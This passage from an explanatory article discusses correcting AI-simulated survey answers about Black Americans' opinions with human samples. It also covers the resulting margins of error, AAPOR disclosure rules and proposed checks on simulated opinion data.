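| 64% (chance alone) | 11.4 points | 62 |
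| 80% | 8.3 points | 118 |
| 85% (the most possible with this error) | 7.0 points | 165 |

If 80% of simulated answers match the real ones, roughly the rate for the whole sample in Verasight's first test, the simulation is as useful as interviewing 18 more Black respondents. At Verasight's average price per interview, those 18 interviews would cost about $80 for a pollster who could invite Black panel members directly.

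If the simulated answers match no more often than chance, the correction makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the simulation altogether. Researchers can prevent this by giving the simulation less weight:

corrected estimate = human mean + w × (simulated mean − simulated mean in the checked sample)

Setting the weight w to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human answers. With the best possible weight and 80% of answers matching, the margin of error is 7.8 points, the same as from surveying about 131 people.

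The checked sample also has to come from the group being studied. Subtracting Verasight's 5-point error for the whole sample would still leave its figure for Black respondents 10 points too high, however many White respondents the researcher had checked. An ordinary poll would include only about eight very conservative Black men, for example, from whom to estimate a correction.

Each question needs its own correction, because a model can overestimate Black respondents' support for one policy and underestimate it for another. The people surveyed to check the model's answers must also be representative of Black Americans, or the correction will carry over any bias in that sample.

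Even perfectly correcting the percentages would not make the individual simulated respondents realistic. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human percentages on every question. On the 2024 election survey, this lowered the six models' scores from 1.28–1.37 to 1.18–1.23, where 1 is as good as a second human sample. A conventional statistical model that reproduced the links between pairs of questions scored 1.09.

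Correcting simulations with Black Americans' own answers is, in principle, the most direct way to remove an average error about the group, whatever its cause. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well this works.

### Guidance for users

Under AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers should not use the words "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. They must identify simulated answers, explain how they produced them and report how many human responses came from each source. A study could follow these rules and still base its results for Black Americans almost entirely on simulated answers, because a count by source doesn't show how many Black people took part. Researchers should therefore also give the number of human respondents in each group they report.

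Rothschild and colleagues consider simulated answers safest for finding faults in a questionnaire before real people see it. They regard filling in missing answers as riskier, and replacing human respondents entirely as riskiest. Where researchers do replace people, they favour first comparing simulated answers with human ones, and generating more simulated answers only if the match is acceptable.

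One proposed check on models that fill in people's missing party affiliation is to confirm that minorities lean Democratic, as they do in real surveys. A model that made every Black respondent a Democrat would pass this check. To catch this serious error, researchers would need to compare the model's percentages with those in real surveys, including the share of Black Republicans.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose three inexpensive checks for organizations that are deciding whether to pay for a comparison with real people:

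- The simulated average opinion should lie between the simulated opinions of the groups that make up the population.
- Answers should stay about the same after a minor update to the model.
- Differences between groups should agree with what people who know the subject expect.

Neumann and colleagues applied the checks to simulated men's and women's ratings of how harmful various claims could be, and no model passed all three. For instance, simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans rose by about 2 points between two versions of GPT-3.5 released seven months apart.

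Expectations are an unreliable standard for judging simulated Black opinion on climate change. The models in Kim and colleagues' study reversed the gender gap among Black respondents, but their answers could seem right to someone who knew that American women generally worry more about global warming than men and expected the same of Black Americans. Neumann and colleagues intend their checks only as a first filter, so the answers of a model that passes them still need to be compared with those of real Black respondents before anyone relies on them for that group.
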